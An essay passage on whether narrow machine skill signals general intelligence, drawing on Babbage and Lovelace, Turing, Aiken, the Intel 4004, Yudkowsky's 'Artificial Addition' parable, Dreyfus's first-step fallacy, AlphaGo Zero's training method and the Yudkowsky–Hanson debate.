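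A calculator's skill is poor evidence about its other abilities because the intelligence behind that skill was its engineers', as with Chollet's hand-written chatbot. To explain the skill, we don't need to suppose that the calculator has any general ability of its own.

Critics of the comparison say that superhuman skill might be a sign of wider ability in a learning system, even if it isn't in a calculator. Training a neural network is a search for settings that score well, and nobody chooses the method the network ends up using. Some methods that score well may also work on tasks outside the training, and the search could find one of them. A calculator couldn't have picked up a broader method by accident, because no search took place.

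This is a good objection to step 4, because it means we can't dismiss a learning system's success just by pointing at a calculator. But it shows only that training *may* produce something broader, and plenty of training doesn't. Each of AlphaZero's networks, for instance, can play only the game it learned. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, calls the intelligence of systems that excel at chess and Go "calculator-like" and contrasts it with that of chatbots, which she thinks are moving towards general intelligence.

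Wei's adder is an even closer comparison. Its learned method covers far more sums than a pocket calculator, which can usually display only about ten digits. But neither can do anything except arithmetic, and only the calculator can divide. Grace's mould could also have been shaped by trial and error. Suppose a machine bent a piece of tin at random thousands of times and kept each change that made the chocolate look more like a rabbit. The mould would still make only rabbits, even though nobody had designed its shape.

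Whether a system learned its skill therefore doesn't settle how broad the skill is, but it does change what we should investigate. We can ask a calculator's designer what its method covers, whereas for a learning system we have to ask what the training rewarded and whether a narrow method would have scored just as well. In Wei's case it would have, because every training example was an addition problem, so nothing in the training favoured a broader method. Training on text about every subject is more promising, because a separate trick for each kind of question would take up much of the network's capacity, and a method that worked for many kinds at once could score better. But such text may already contain the answers to whatever we then ask the model.

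## What turns a calculator into a general-purpose machine?

A calculator can't gain a second skill by doing more sums. Calculating machines became general-purpose only because people redesigned them to follow instructions that users could change. Charles Babbage, a nineteenth-century English inventor, designed both kinds of machine, and Ada Lovelace explained the difference in 1843.

### Babbage's two engines

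Babbage intended his Difference Engine to produce mathematical tables, such as the ones sailors and astronomers used. It relied on a trick that turns many calculations into additions. For example, the gaps between the square numbers 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7, and each gap is 2 more than the one before. To find the next square, you add 2 to 7 to get the next gap, 9, and then add 9 to 16 to get 25. You can keep finding squares this way without multiplying anything.

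The engine could "do nothing but add", as Lovelace wrote in *Notes by the Translator*, her notes to an article about Babbage's later machine. Its seven columns of numbered discs performed six additions in succession, so it could tabulate any formula made from powers of *x* up to *x*⁶. It could subtract or multiply only if somebody could turn the problem into additions. Somebody also had to work out the starting numbers by hand.

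The later machine, the Analytical Engine, would have taken its instructions from punched cards. Babbage borrowed these from the Jacquard loom, where they controlled the pattern in the cloth. In his design, the engine kept its numbers in a "storehouse" and did its arithmetic in a "mill". Some cards set the mill to add, subtract, multiply or divide, and others selected the numbers to use and where to put the result. In one of Lovelace's examples, the cards make the mill multiply seven times to work out 5 × 98⁷. With different cards, the same mechanism would multiply 34 times to work out 98³⁵.

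In her footnotes to the *Sketch of The Analytical Engine*, Lovelace explains that Babbage could have built a Difference Engine for higher powers of *x*, but each extra power would have needed more machinery, whereas the Analytical Engine could handle any power with the machinery it had. She adds that the Analytical Engine could check which of several possible results had occurred and select its next step accordingly.

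Lovelace thought the Analytical Engine might act on things other than numbers, if people could express the relations between those things as operations it could perform. For example, if they could do this for the pitches of musical notes, the engine might compose elaborate music. She didn't know whether Babbage had ever thought of his machine this way.

She also denied that the Analytical Engine had grown out of the Difference Engine, writing that the ideas behind it had occurred independently. People assumed otherwise because Babbage had invented both, one soon after the other. If she was right, even his own work on an adding machine didn't lead him to the general one. Nobody built a full-scale Analytical Engine, as *Lovelace and Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 Notes* points out, so its generality remained theoretical.

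### Turing's universal machine

In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), the mathematician Alan Turing showed how little a machine needs to be fully general. His machines work on a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. A machine reads one square at a time, and a finite list of rules determines what it writes there, which way it moves and which rules it uses next.

A machine that adds 1 to a number, for instance, can start at the last digit and follow three rules. If the digit is 9, the machine writes 0 and moves one square to the left. For any other digit, it writes the next one up and stops. If the square is blank, it writes 1 and stops. These rules turn 499 into 500 and 999 into 1000, and they work for a number of any length.

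This machine is as narrow as a calculator, or narrower. But its rules are a short list, which we can write in code on a tape. Turing's idea was to build one machine that reads the coded rules of any other machine and does what that machine would have done. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* reproduces the opening of the section in which he announced that a single machine can compute every computable sequence. You can give this machine a new task by changing what's on the tape, without altering the machine itself.

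Paulson (2022), in *On Turing machines*, objects to the claim that Turing invented the computer. Paulson writes that Turing's machines weren't designs for real computers, and that Turing himself said they modelled a man writing on paper at a desk. That model helps show why universality requires so little. A clerk who can read a symbol, look up a rule, write a symbol and move along can carry out any computation, given enough paper and time, without being good at mathematics.

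A general-purpose machine can run any program, which is different from having general ability. A new computer with no software is general-purpose, but like a clerk with no instructions, it can't compute anything. Somebody has to give it a program even to do sums.

### Aiken's amazing coincidence

Howard Aiken, a Harvard physicist, wanted a machine to do his arithmetic because the equations in his doctoral thesis required too many small calculations to finish by hand without mistakes. In 1937 he proposed an automatic calculator that would follow a long sequence of instructions. IBM built it and, with Aiken, unveiled it in 1944 as the Automatic Sequence Controlled Calculator, later known as the Harvard Mark I. It read its program from punched paper tape.

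Before the Mark I, IBM already sold machines that could do short sequences of arithmetic. In *Bessie*, a chapter of the history *Reckoners*, Ceruzzi argues that the Mark I was more than a fancier version of these because it could follow a sequence of any length. IBM's engineers and executives didn't see this very clearly at the time. A general-purpose machine may still have a very narrow job. The Mark I spent most of its life printing tables of Bessel functions, which engineers use to describe vibrations, among other things, and its programmers called it Bessie.

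Aiken is now better known for a remark he made in a lecture in Darmstadt in October 1955, often misdated to 1956. He said he would consider it "the most amazing coincidence" if the same basic logic suited both a machine for solving differential equations and one for making out department-store bills. Since one computer can easily do both, the remark looks like a mistake by someone who didn't know Turing's work.

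Copeland (2004), in *Unfair to Aiken*, argues that people misread the remark because they overlooked its context. Cook (2021), in *Differential Equations and Department Stores*, quotes an account of the lecture according to which Aiken's point was practical. Scientific computing involved little data and complicated processing, while business computing involved a lot of data and simple processing, so a machine designed for one was far from ideal for the other. A reader commenting on Cook's post adds that IBM was then selling the 701 to scientists and the 702 to businesses.

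Aiken's point is compatible with Turing's. A universal machine can run any program if it has enough time and memory, but it may run some too slowly to be useful. A special-purpose machine may be much better at its one task. Engineers therefore had good reasons to keep building special-purpose machines long after they knew how to build general ones.

### A computer inside a calculator

The Intel 4004, which Intel advertised in 1971 as a computer on a chip, began as a part for a calculator. In 1969, the Japanese company behind the Busicom brand asked Intel to make chips for several models of calculator and similar office machines. The company wanted 12 custom chips, according to Intel's *Announcing a New Era of Integrated Electronics*.

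The chip's designers, Faggin, Hoff and colleagues (1996), recall in *history of 4004* that Busicom's own design was already partly programmable, so that different models could share the same chips. Marcian Hoff, the Intel engineer assigned as liaison with Busicom, was surprised at how complicated the design was compared with the general-purpose computers he had used. He proposed that Intel make a small general-purpose computer and program it to behave like a calculator. Short programs of simple instructions would handle much of what Busicom had planned to do with special circuits.

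Busicom chose Hoff's approach. The finished calculator used one 4004 processor, with its program in four separate memory chips. A customer who wanted a square-root key got a fifth memory chip, and the processor stayed the same because only the instructions had to change.

Even then, most people at Intel thought the 4004 was good mainly for calculators and similar products. Federico Faggin, who led the detailed design, disagreed. He used a 4004 to control the machine that tested new 4004s and showed Intel's management the result as proof that the chip had other uses. In May 1971 Intel obtained the right to sell it for anything except desktop calculators. Faggin and colleagues write that by the mid-1990s simple processors of this kind controlled microwave ovens and computer keyboards, and that pocket calculators contained microprocessors.

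This complicates the calculator argument a little. A Busicom calculator could only calculate, so it's still a good example of a narrow machine. But its processor was general-purpose, and the calculator was narrow because of its program. You couldn't have discovered this just by giving it sums.

The later machines were general because people could change their instructions without rebuilding them. Tabulating squares would not have brought a Difference Engine any closer to being an Analytical Engine. None of these machines could learn from practice, so we can't infer from them whether practice at one task could make a *learning* system more general.

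Aiken wanted to get through the calculations in his thesis, and Busicom wanted cheaper calculators. Both projects ended in a programmable machine, so the pursuit of a narrow skill helped to produce general-purpose machines through what engineers learned.

### A world without the carry rule

Eliezer Yudkowsky's parable *Artificial Addition* (2007) is about engineers trying to build a skill they don't understand. The people in it evolved the ability to add but have no idea how they do it. Their calculators store a huge table of sums that experts typed in for numbers from zero to one hundred. If you enter 200 + 200, the calculator displays "Error: Outrange".

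Many philosophers in this imagined world conclude that calculators only simulate addition. Narrow calculators are common, but nobody has built an "Artificial General Arithmetician". The best experts think it will take at least a century to make a calculator that adds as well as a twelve-year-old.

They have the same problem as any lookup table for sums. A table with 10,000 entries, one for each pair of numbers from 0 to 99, doesn't include 200 + 200, and allowing both numbers one more digit makes the table 100 times larger.

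Schoolchildren get by with the 100 sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, plus the rule for carrying. For 200 + 200, they need only 0 + 0 = 0, twice, and 2 + 2 = 4. Something like 4,867 + 9,358 takes a few more steps:

- 7 + 8 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1.
- 6 + 5 + 1 = 12, so write 2 and carry 1.
- 8 + 3 + 1 = 12, so write 2 and carry 1.
- 4 + 9 + 1 = 14, so write 14.

The answer is 14,225. A table of this and every other sum of two numbers with up to four digits would need 100 million entries. The same rule works unchanged for numbers with four digits or four thousand.

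The rule works because written numbers have parts. Yudkowsky points out that a computer chip can add two large numbers because it represents each one as an ordered row of bits. The experts in the parable treat "thirty-seven" as a label with no parts, so they can't see what 37 has in common with 237 and treat each new sum as a separate fact.

A calculating machine can make good use of stored answers. Ceruzzi describes the IBM Type 601, sold in the 1930s, which multiplied eight-digit numbers by looking up products in a stored table. A complete table for eight-digit numbers would have needed 10¹⁶ entries. The 601 needed only a 10 × 10 table because its designers understood how to build a large product out of small ones.

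The carry rule makes a machine general only within addition, whereas the Analytical Engine could have switched tasks when somebody changed its cards. In the parable, arithmetic stands for intelligence and the carry rule for whatever insight AI researchers were missing in 2007.

Yudkowsky draws two morals. The first is that it's dangerous to believe statements that you couldn't work out again from your own knowledge. The calculators in the story can play back "twenty-one plus sixteen equals thirty-seven", as a tape recorder could, but they can't produce a sum that nobody has given them. The second is that it's dangerous to work around a basic confusion instead of trying to clear it up.

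In Yudkowsky's parable, several people propose ways to build a machine that can do general arithmetic. One wants the machine to learn how numbers are related, as children do by looking at sets of apples. Another wants it to understand ordinary language so that it can learn sums from the Web. A third thinks calculators just need as much computing power as a brain, and predicts from the steady improvement of computer chips that they will have it on 27 April 2031, between 4:00 and 4:30 in the morning. A fourth recommends neural networks because you can train them to do things without knowing how they do them. Yudkowsky objects that none of them is looking for the insight that would make numbers stop being mysterious.

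### How well has the parable aged?

Engineers built language models roughly as these onlookers suggested, by training large neural networks on text from the Web with enormous amounts of computing power. The resulting models can do a very wide range of tasks, and nobody had to work out what intelligence is first. The plan worked, although Yudkowsky had written of such plans that "somehow the clever ideas never work".

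In July 2023, a critic argued that the parable went wrong by treating intelligence like arithmetic. Arithmetic is much simpler than language, so learning to read is a very roundabout way to learn to add. But using language and learning from examples are plausibly parts of intelligence. If people have also written down most of what they know, including how to reason, then learning from text might be one of the best ways to become intelligent. According to the critic, Yudkowsky assumed that intelligence has a core simpler than language and that our other mental abilities follow from it, and the comparison with arithmetic works only if that is true.

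The critic thought language models were evidence against the assumption, not a refutation of it. If a simple core existed and language depended on it, you would expect engineers to find the core before they got language, but they got language first.

Others defended the parable by saying it was about understanding, not about what people can build. Arithmetic is far simpler than whatever a language model does when it adds, so a model that can add doesn't explain addition to anyone. Similarly, a model that behaves intelligently may leave us as confused about intelligence as before. Humans were already an example, since evolution produced them without understanding anything, and having a mind doesn't tell you how minds work.

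This defence preserves much of the parable. People who train a language model don't thereby learn how it works, and they may be unable to predict where it will fail. Whether a system stores answers or can work them out is also still a useful question, and researchers can investigate it in networks that add. But Yudkowsky also made a claim about building things that the defence doesn't cover. He wrote that until you know your idea will work, it won't, and this turned out to be false.

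The parable contains a counterexample of its own. One of the foolish onlookers proposes to develop a general arithmetician by evolution, as nature did. Everybody in the story can add because they evolved, so a process with no insight has already solved the problem once.

Wei's adding network is close to another of the mocked proposals. It learned from examples to add numbers far longer than any it had trained on. Wei chose a design that suits addition very well, so this isn't a pure case of success without understanding, but nobody had to type in the carry rule. Training can sometimes find the general method if the network's design makes such a method easy to learn.

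### Is there a threshold for general intelligence?

The question about a simple core came up again in 2023 in a debate among people who work on AI safety. Some of them argued that general intelligence is a distinct algorithm, which a system either has or lacks. They mainly compared it to universal computation. A machine is *Turing-complete* if it could carry out any computation, given enough memory and time. A machine that falls just short can't do some things that every Turing-complete machine can do, so the boundary between them is sharp.

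On this view, a generally intelligent mind must be able to describe any new situation, which is why Turing-completeness matters, and to plan using any description it forms. If you had completely forgotten noughts and crosses, and someone explained the rules and gave you an hour to think, you would probably win most games against a machine that moves at random. You'd notice from the rules alone that the centre square is valuable, without playing thousands of games. Supporters of the threshold think that this takes a special algorithm, which people have and other animals lack.

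If they are right, we can infer little about systems above the threshold from the successes of systems below it. A system's abilities could grow dramatically after it crosses the threshold, though perhaps not immediately, because a newly formed general algorithm might at first have little influence over what the system does.

Critics replied that the comparison with computation supports the opposite conclusion, because the threshold for universal computation is extremely low. A computer with only one kind of instruction can reach it. So can Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Past that threshold there is no higher level of universality, but the machine still has no useful skills, and finding good programs for it is the hard part. The critics suspected that minds are similar. Many animals may have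 the basic machinery for general thought, and people may be so much more capable because language and culture let them accumulate ideas over generations.

One critic asked what we should expect to see if there were a sharp threshold so low that even the small neural networks of 1995 had crossed it. A supporter answered that we would see the same algorithm everywhere. If a simple method could solve all sorts of problems efficiently, and even small networks could learn it, people would surely have found it and written it out by hand. Calculators, sorting programs and image recognition would all use it. Since they don't, the supporter concluded that the general algorithm is useful only to a system that already has a complicated picture of the world, and is overkill for simple problems, so a small network would learn a narrow method instead.

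The critic agreed that a general algorithm would be overkill for a calculator. In the critic's view, general-purpose methods exist and are neither new nor mysterious, but they are inefficient and have a large fixed overhead. Nobody would use one to add two numbers when a few circuits can do it faster. The two sides gave almost the same explanation of why calculators don't use a general algorithm, so we can't use calculators to decide which side is right.

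Aiken would have recognised this explanation, since he was warning that a machine suited to one kind of work is often poorly suited to another. The Busicom calculator did run on general-purpose hardware, but that gave it no ability beyond its program, which fits the critics' point about computation. Supporters can reply that their claim was about having an algorithm for planning, not about hardware, and that the calculator's program had no such algorithm.

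It's also possible for there to be a sharp line without a sudden change in whatever lies underneath. One participant in the debate suggested thinking of a sum in which each term is *r* times the one before:

*a* + *ar* + *ar*² + *ar*³ + … = *a* ÷ (1 − *r*), as long as *r* is at least 0 and less than 1

If *r* is 0.5, the total is 2*a*. At 0.8 it is 5*a*, and at 0.9 it is 10*a*. At 1, the total has no limit if *a* is positive. We could read *r* as the average number of further useful ideas that a system gets from each idea it has. Then *r* could rise steadily while the results improved, slowly at first and later very fast, but the system could keep going indefinitely only when *r* reached 1. Systems just below that threshold would already be impressive, so there would be plenty of warning.

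It's hard to test this by looking at what systems do. Even supporters of the threshold accepted that, from the outside, a weak general intelligence might be indistinguishable from a very capable system that lacked the special algorithm. But critics could point out that people once thought logic, planning, strategy games and language each needed a core of general intelligence, and engineers kept finding ways to build these abilities without identifying any such core. The example of universal computation does little to offset that record, because engineers built universal computers decades ago and somebody still had to write or train a program for each task.

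## Is success at one task a first step towards general ability?

None of the early computers could learn from practice. Among systems that do learn, the human brain is the most encouraging example. Natural selection shaped it to help our ancestors survive and have children, and people have since used it to do physics and land on the moon. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was sceptical about AI. In 1965 he compared researchers who reported progress to a man who climbs a tree and claims to be on his way to the moon.

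### From the savannah to the moon

The evolutionary argument goes like this:

1. Natural selection shaped human brains by favouring people who survived and had children in ancestral conditions. They had to find food, make tools and deal with one another.
2. It didn't favour anyone for being good at physics, programming or rocketry, because nobody did those things.
3. People can learn all of them anyway.
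4. So selecting for success at some tasks can produce ability at very different tasks.
5. Training a neural network also selects for success at some tasks, so it might do the same.

Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a bee can't take up dam-building. A person can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb inside it. Physics is also far too recent for evolution to have produced a special faculty for it, so physicists must be using abilities that their ancestors had for other reasons. (AI researchers such as Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis disagree about whether to call human abilities "general", but they are clearly very wide.)

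One explanation is that tasks which look very different involve some of the same mental work. A ship's captain and a blacksmith both have to break a long job into stages and correct their movements as they go. A brain that got better at planning in stages would improve at both trades, and at others that nobody had invented yet. Some defenders of the argument think we underestimate this overlap because we notice the equipment and overlook the planning.

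That can't be true of every pair of tasks, though, or a program that plays superhuman Go would be good at much else besides.

The evolutionary argument also rests on a single case, humans. Evolution has produced millions of species, and nearly all of them have abilities suited to their own way of life, so wide abilities like ours are the exception. We would find our own case just as impressive however unlikely it was, because only a species with wide abilities can wonder where they came from.

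Our ancestors' tasks may not have been narrow. They tracked animals, remembered which plants were poisonous, guessed what their neighbours were planning and taught their children. Natural selection applied one criterion, roughly the number of surviving descendants, to many different problems. Training a Go program also applies one criterion, winning, but only to Go. If variety made human abilities broad, our history supports training on many different tasks and gives little reason to expect broad ability from training on one.

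Culture probably contributed a lot as well. People lived for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone did physics, and the engineers who reached the moon relied on centuries of other people's results. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky describes disagreeing with the economist Robin Hanson about this. Yudkowsky thought that humans had a better brain design than chimpanzees and that this mattered a lot. Hanson replied that it looked like a one-time gain from letting people accumulate knowledge through culture. If Hanson is right, an individual brain is less general than the moon landing suggests.

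The biologist John Maynard Smith and the blogger Scott Alexander have drawn opposite conclusions about whether human intelligence evolved gradually. According to Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, Maynard Smith concluded that human-level intelligence isn't on the same scale as the cleverness of other primates, and that it took an evolutionary discontinuity linked to language. In *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, Alexander points out that human brains are remarkably similar to rat brains, only much bigger, and takes this as a sign that you can get human intelligence by scaling up a basic brain. Maynard Smith's explanation is language and Alexander's is brain size, so neither claims that our ancestors became generally intelligent by getting very good at one task.

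Step 5 also omits a difference between evolution and most training. Evolution produced brains that can learn physics during a lifetime, not brains that already know it. In Chollet's terms, the evolved brain is the learner, whereas a trained Go network is only the finished skill program. The comparison would be closer if training rewarded a system for learning well, so that the trained system could pick up new tasks by itself.

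### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) reviewed four areas of AI: game playing, problem solving, language translation and pattern recognition. In most of them he found early, dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulties. In translation, for instance, researchers soon built mechanical dictionaries that converted a text piece by piece. Over the next ten years, five government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research and mainly gained a better idea of how complicated language is.

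The same thing happened in chess. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. He then wrote a chess program with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw. In its last official game, in October 1960, the program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves.

The researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". By that definition, Dreyfus wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim tangible progress towards flight to the moon. The climber does get closer to the moon, but he can't get much closer by climbing. A forum post called *The Mountaineer's Fallacy* makes the same point with Mount Everest. The summit is about 9 kilometres up and the moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so a mountaineer at the top has covered roughly 0.002% of the distance and can't cover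 the rest on foot.

People now call this mistake the first-step fallacy. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) traces the name to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, from whom Dreyfus took it for a later paper. In that later paper, Dreyfus also credited his brother Stuart, an engineer, with a version of the joke in which a monkey climbs the tree. In the 1965 version the climber is a man, and Dreyfus doesn't mention Stuart at that point, though he thanks him for suggestions at the front.

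Bar-Hillel knew the problem from machine translation. He was the chief organiser of a conference on it at MIT in 1952, and by 1960 he was arguing that fully automatic, high-quality translation was a dream. In his best-known example, retold in Asia Times (2020), Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A translator has to know that "pen" here means a playpen. Readers know because a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen, but the story doesn't mention sizes. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work out the meaning.

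He also explained the early optimism, in a passage Dreyfus quotes. Researchers had quickly solved a large number of problems, but these were the simplest ones. The "few" that remained were very hard, but anyone who judged progress by the number of problems solved would have thought the work was nearly finished.

Dreyfus went further and argued that intelligent activities don't form a continuum. He thought digital computers could do rote association and tasks with complete and simple rules, such as elementary logic. They could play chess only to a small extent, because there are too many possible moves to work through. They couldn't cope with everyday language, because what a word means depends on a context that nobody can spell out in full. So a program that proved theorems in logic was no sign that another would soon understand English. He compared AI researchers to alchemists who had distilled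 quicksilver from what seemed to be dirt, and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold.

Many AI researchers were unimpressed by Dreyfus's arguments. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) accused him of reviving an old game of inventing curious arguments about AI. Papert's favourite example was the argument that a computer-controlled mechanical arm couldn't be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong.

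Dreyfus's paper has turned out to be a poor forecast. He thought the boundary was near, but Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and today's language models can work out which meaning of "pen" is intended in "the box was in the pen". Dreyfus did leave room for machines of another kind. He quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had wondered about a computer that worked with patterns and vague similarities, and whose separate components had no easily described function. This describes a neural network fairly well. Dreyfus insisted that such a machine couldn't be a digital computer, but neural networks run on digital chips.

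Whether or not the forecast is right, a method's success on the easy part of a problem isn't enough to show whether it will solve the rest.

### Was GPT-3 a first step?

Mitchell revived the argument in 2021 by listing "narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence" as the first of four common fallacies about AI. A workshop report, *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), spells out the idea Mitchell was rejecting, that progress in one domain of AI is ultimately progress towards AI that works in every domain.

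In one sense there is a continuum from narrow to general ability, since a system can be competent across more tasks or fewer. But a chess program that gets better at chess doesn't move along it. I think this is the best way to read Mitchell's complaint, and that the complaint, read this way, is right. It doesn't settle whether any particular advance makes systems competent across more tasks.

Mitchell gives three examples of systems that people had called first steps towards general ability: Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Mitchell, like Dreyfus, thinks the obstacle to general ability has always been common sense. Mitchell also warns that neural networks often learn shortcuts, which are patterns that give the right answers on the training examples for the wrong reasons and don't carry over to new situations.

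GPT-3 differs from the other two because of its few-shot learning. If you give a model of this kind a few examples of a task in its input, it can often do the next one. For example, if you write "cat → tac", "lamp → pmal" and then "stone →", the model may reverse the word without any further training. One AI safety researcher replied to Mitchell that this ability made it misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence. These models, especially early ones, could perform poorly, but a system that can pick up tasks from examples is different in kind from one that plays better chess. It has some of the skill-acquiring ability that Chollet wanted to measure.

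The same researcher agreed with Mitchell that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited practice data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with very little. But the researcher argued that if chess and Go turned out to be easy for machines, we should be open to mathematics and physics being easy too. Someone objected that chess and Go are finite games on small boards, whereas mathematics is open-ended. The objection was reasonable, but language models have since reached gold-medal standard at mathematical olympiads.

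*Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* gives rough numbers for how close different systems are to general intelligence. If full general intelligence is 100% and a chess program scores 0.001%, the reviewer would give GPT-3 about 1%, which is 100 times less than full general intelligence and 1,000 times more than the chess program. The reviewer admitted that the method behind these figures was dumb, and you could easily choose others. The reviewer also thought the first-step fallacy was real, because researchers tend to tailor their methods to the task and then expect progress to continue at the same rate.

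But the review points out that once researchers had solved chess-like games, they could apply the techniques to other problems that involve searching through possible moves. DeepMind went quickly from AlphaGo to MuZero, which also learned to play Atari video games. *The Mountaineer's Fallacy* similarly accepts that when nobody knows how to approach the real problem, it can be sensible to work on related ones until someone finds a way. So a narrow success may be useful to the people who achieved it even if the program itself can't be developed further.

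### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles. It had learned partly by imitating expert players. The following year DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains how it learned.

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network. It takes the positions of the stones, now and over the last few moves, and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. At first both outputs are useless because the network's weights are random.

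To choose a move, the program searches by simulating 1,600 short continuations of the game, which takes about 0.4 seconds. It favours moves that the network rates highly, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves that it hasn't tried much. Then it counts how often it explored each move.

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. During the search, B keeps leading to good positions, so the program explores it 1,000 times, compared with 400 times for A and 200 for C. These counts give revised probabilities of 25% for A, 62.5% for B and 12.5% for C. Because the search looks ahead, the revised probabilities usually favour stronger moves, so training adjusts the network's probabilities towards the revised ones. When the game ends, training also adjusts the network's estimate of the winner towards the actual result.

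The amount that training tries to reduce is

error = (*z* − *v*)² − (π₁ log *p*₁ + π₂ log *p*₂ + …)

plus a small penalty that discourages the network from relying on very large numbers. Here *z* is the result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and *v* is the network's prediction of it. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, the first part of the error is 0.8² = 0.64. The *p*s are the network's probabilities for each move and the πs are the search's. The second part of the error is smallest when the two sets match.

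The improved network then makes the next search better, which gives the network better targets to learn from, so the program can improve without a teacher. In three days it played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, a version that had used human data and beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

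Silver and colleagues also trained a copy of the network to predict the moves of human experts. This copy predicted human moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use, and later favoured some that they had never played. Beginners learn early about "ladders", chases that can run right across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

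Much of its strength came from the search. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the 40-day program scored 5,185. Without looking ahead, the network scored 3,055, less than the version that beat Lee.

The procedure depends on features of Go. The program knows the rules exactly, so it can work out the result of any move without trying it in the world. Every game has a clear winner, and playing another game takes very little computation. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would help with "other structured problems", such as protein folding, saving energy and finding new materials. They were right to say "structured", because the method had no obvious way to learn from problems without clear rules and results.

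### From Go to chess and shogi

AlphaZero, the next version, needed few changes. AlphaGo Zero was designed for games that end in a win or a loss, so Silver and colleagues allowed for draws. A Go position means the same thing if you rotate or reflect the board, and AlphaGo Zero used this to get eight training examples from each position. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move only forwards, so AlphaZero did not use the extra examples, even for Go.

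In matches of 100 games each, AlphaZero lost none to the chess program Stockfish and eight to Elmo, the champion shogi program. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because it used its network to select the most promising ones. Shogi was a harder test than chess in one respect, since it has about 10⁷¹ possible positions and chess has about 10⁴⁷. *Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first to show that a program can be both general and strong.

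It was general only in a limited sense, since each trained network still knew only one game. Nor could any of the networks look beyond the board. A person who badly wanted to beat Lee Sedol might think of telephoning him in the middle of the night so that he'd be tired the next day. AlphaGo couldn't have thought of this, because it knew nothing about telephones or sleep, and its training gave it no way to find out. (Other researchers later beat superhuman Go programs with odd strategies, so even skill at Go can have large gaps.)

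Alexander argues that AlphaZero's learning algorithm is neither infinitely narrow nor infinitely general. It can learn board games but not how to invent rockets, because it can't play rocket design against itself millions of times and see who wins. Between AlphaZero's algorithm and a fully general one, there could be algorithms that learn any video game, then any skill, then whole careers. On this picture, progress means widening the range of things the algorithm can learn, and making the trained Go player stronger contributes nothing.

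### One simple method, or one more tool?

Yudkowsky and Hanson had long disagreed about whether a single AI system might suddenly overtake the rest of the world, an outcome they called "foom". They resumed the argument in October 2017 in response to AlphaGo Zero.

As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson doubted that a system's basic design mattered much compared with knowledge about each domain, which people build up slowly, and special components, which many companies would supply. AlphaGo Zero seemed to contradict both parts of this view. Go players had spent centuries working out tactics and corner sequences. DeepMind discarded all of this knowledge, and the program got stronger. The design also became simpler, with one network replacing two, and a single laboratory built it.

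Yudkowsky was also struck by how fast Go programs improved. Within about two years, they went from never having beaten a professional to being so far ahead that the contest was no longer interesting. He had expected rapid gains mainly from AI systems that improve themselves, but these came without any self-improvement.

He admitted that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI" and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise by itself. But he argued that if Hanson were right that progress had to be slow, specific to each domain and dependent on components from a large market, a simple program with no general intelligence shouldn't have been able to succeed as AlphaGo did. He wrote that he himself would have lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress, because reality had turned out more extreme than his own position.

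Hanson answered that computer science already had simple general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists far better than we do, and linear regression, a standard way of fitting a line to data, makes better predictions than people in many fields. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, but saw no reason to think it was the last one anyone would need, or close to it. Software that does a wide range of things usually combines many simple tools in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is the hard part. He thought progress was slow when averaged over everything people do, and that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries.

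In the discussion that followed, Hanson described the news as the difference between having *N* simple general tools and having *N* + 1. One reader thought this understated its importance. Earlier game programs had needed complicated combinations of parts to capture the structure of a game, and here one method had replaced much of that. If this kept happening, systems could become broader without becoming more complex. Another reader defended Hanson's view by comparing general ability to a toolbox. A good toolbox is general because it has a saw, a hammer and other tools that you combine differently for each job. It doesn't have separate tools for building wardrobes and chests, or one tool that does everything. The human brain might be general in the same way.

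AlphaZero arrived a few weeks later and learned chess and shogi as well as Go, which weakened the idea that DeepMind's method relied on something special about Go. But chess and shogi also have exact rules and a clear result, so Hanson could accept that the method was a bit more versatile than it had seemed and keep the rest of his view. Neither side could settle the argument with board games, because they disagreed about what it takes for a system to be broad, and no broad AI system existed yet.

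### What language models changed

Hanson had said that better evidence on whether strong, broad systems must be complex would come from looking at such systems. In 2017 the human brain was arguably the only one available, and nobody understood it well enough to settle the matter. Language models have since given us another example.

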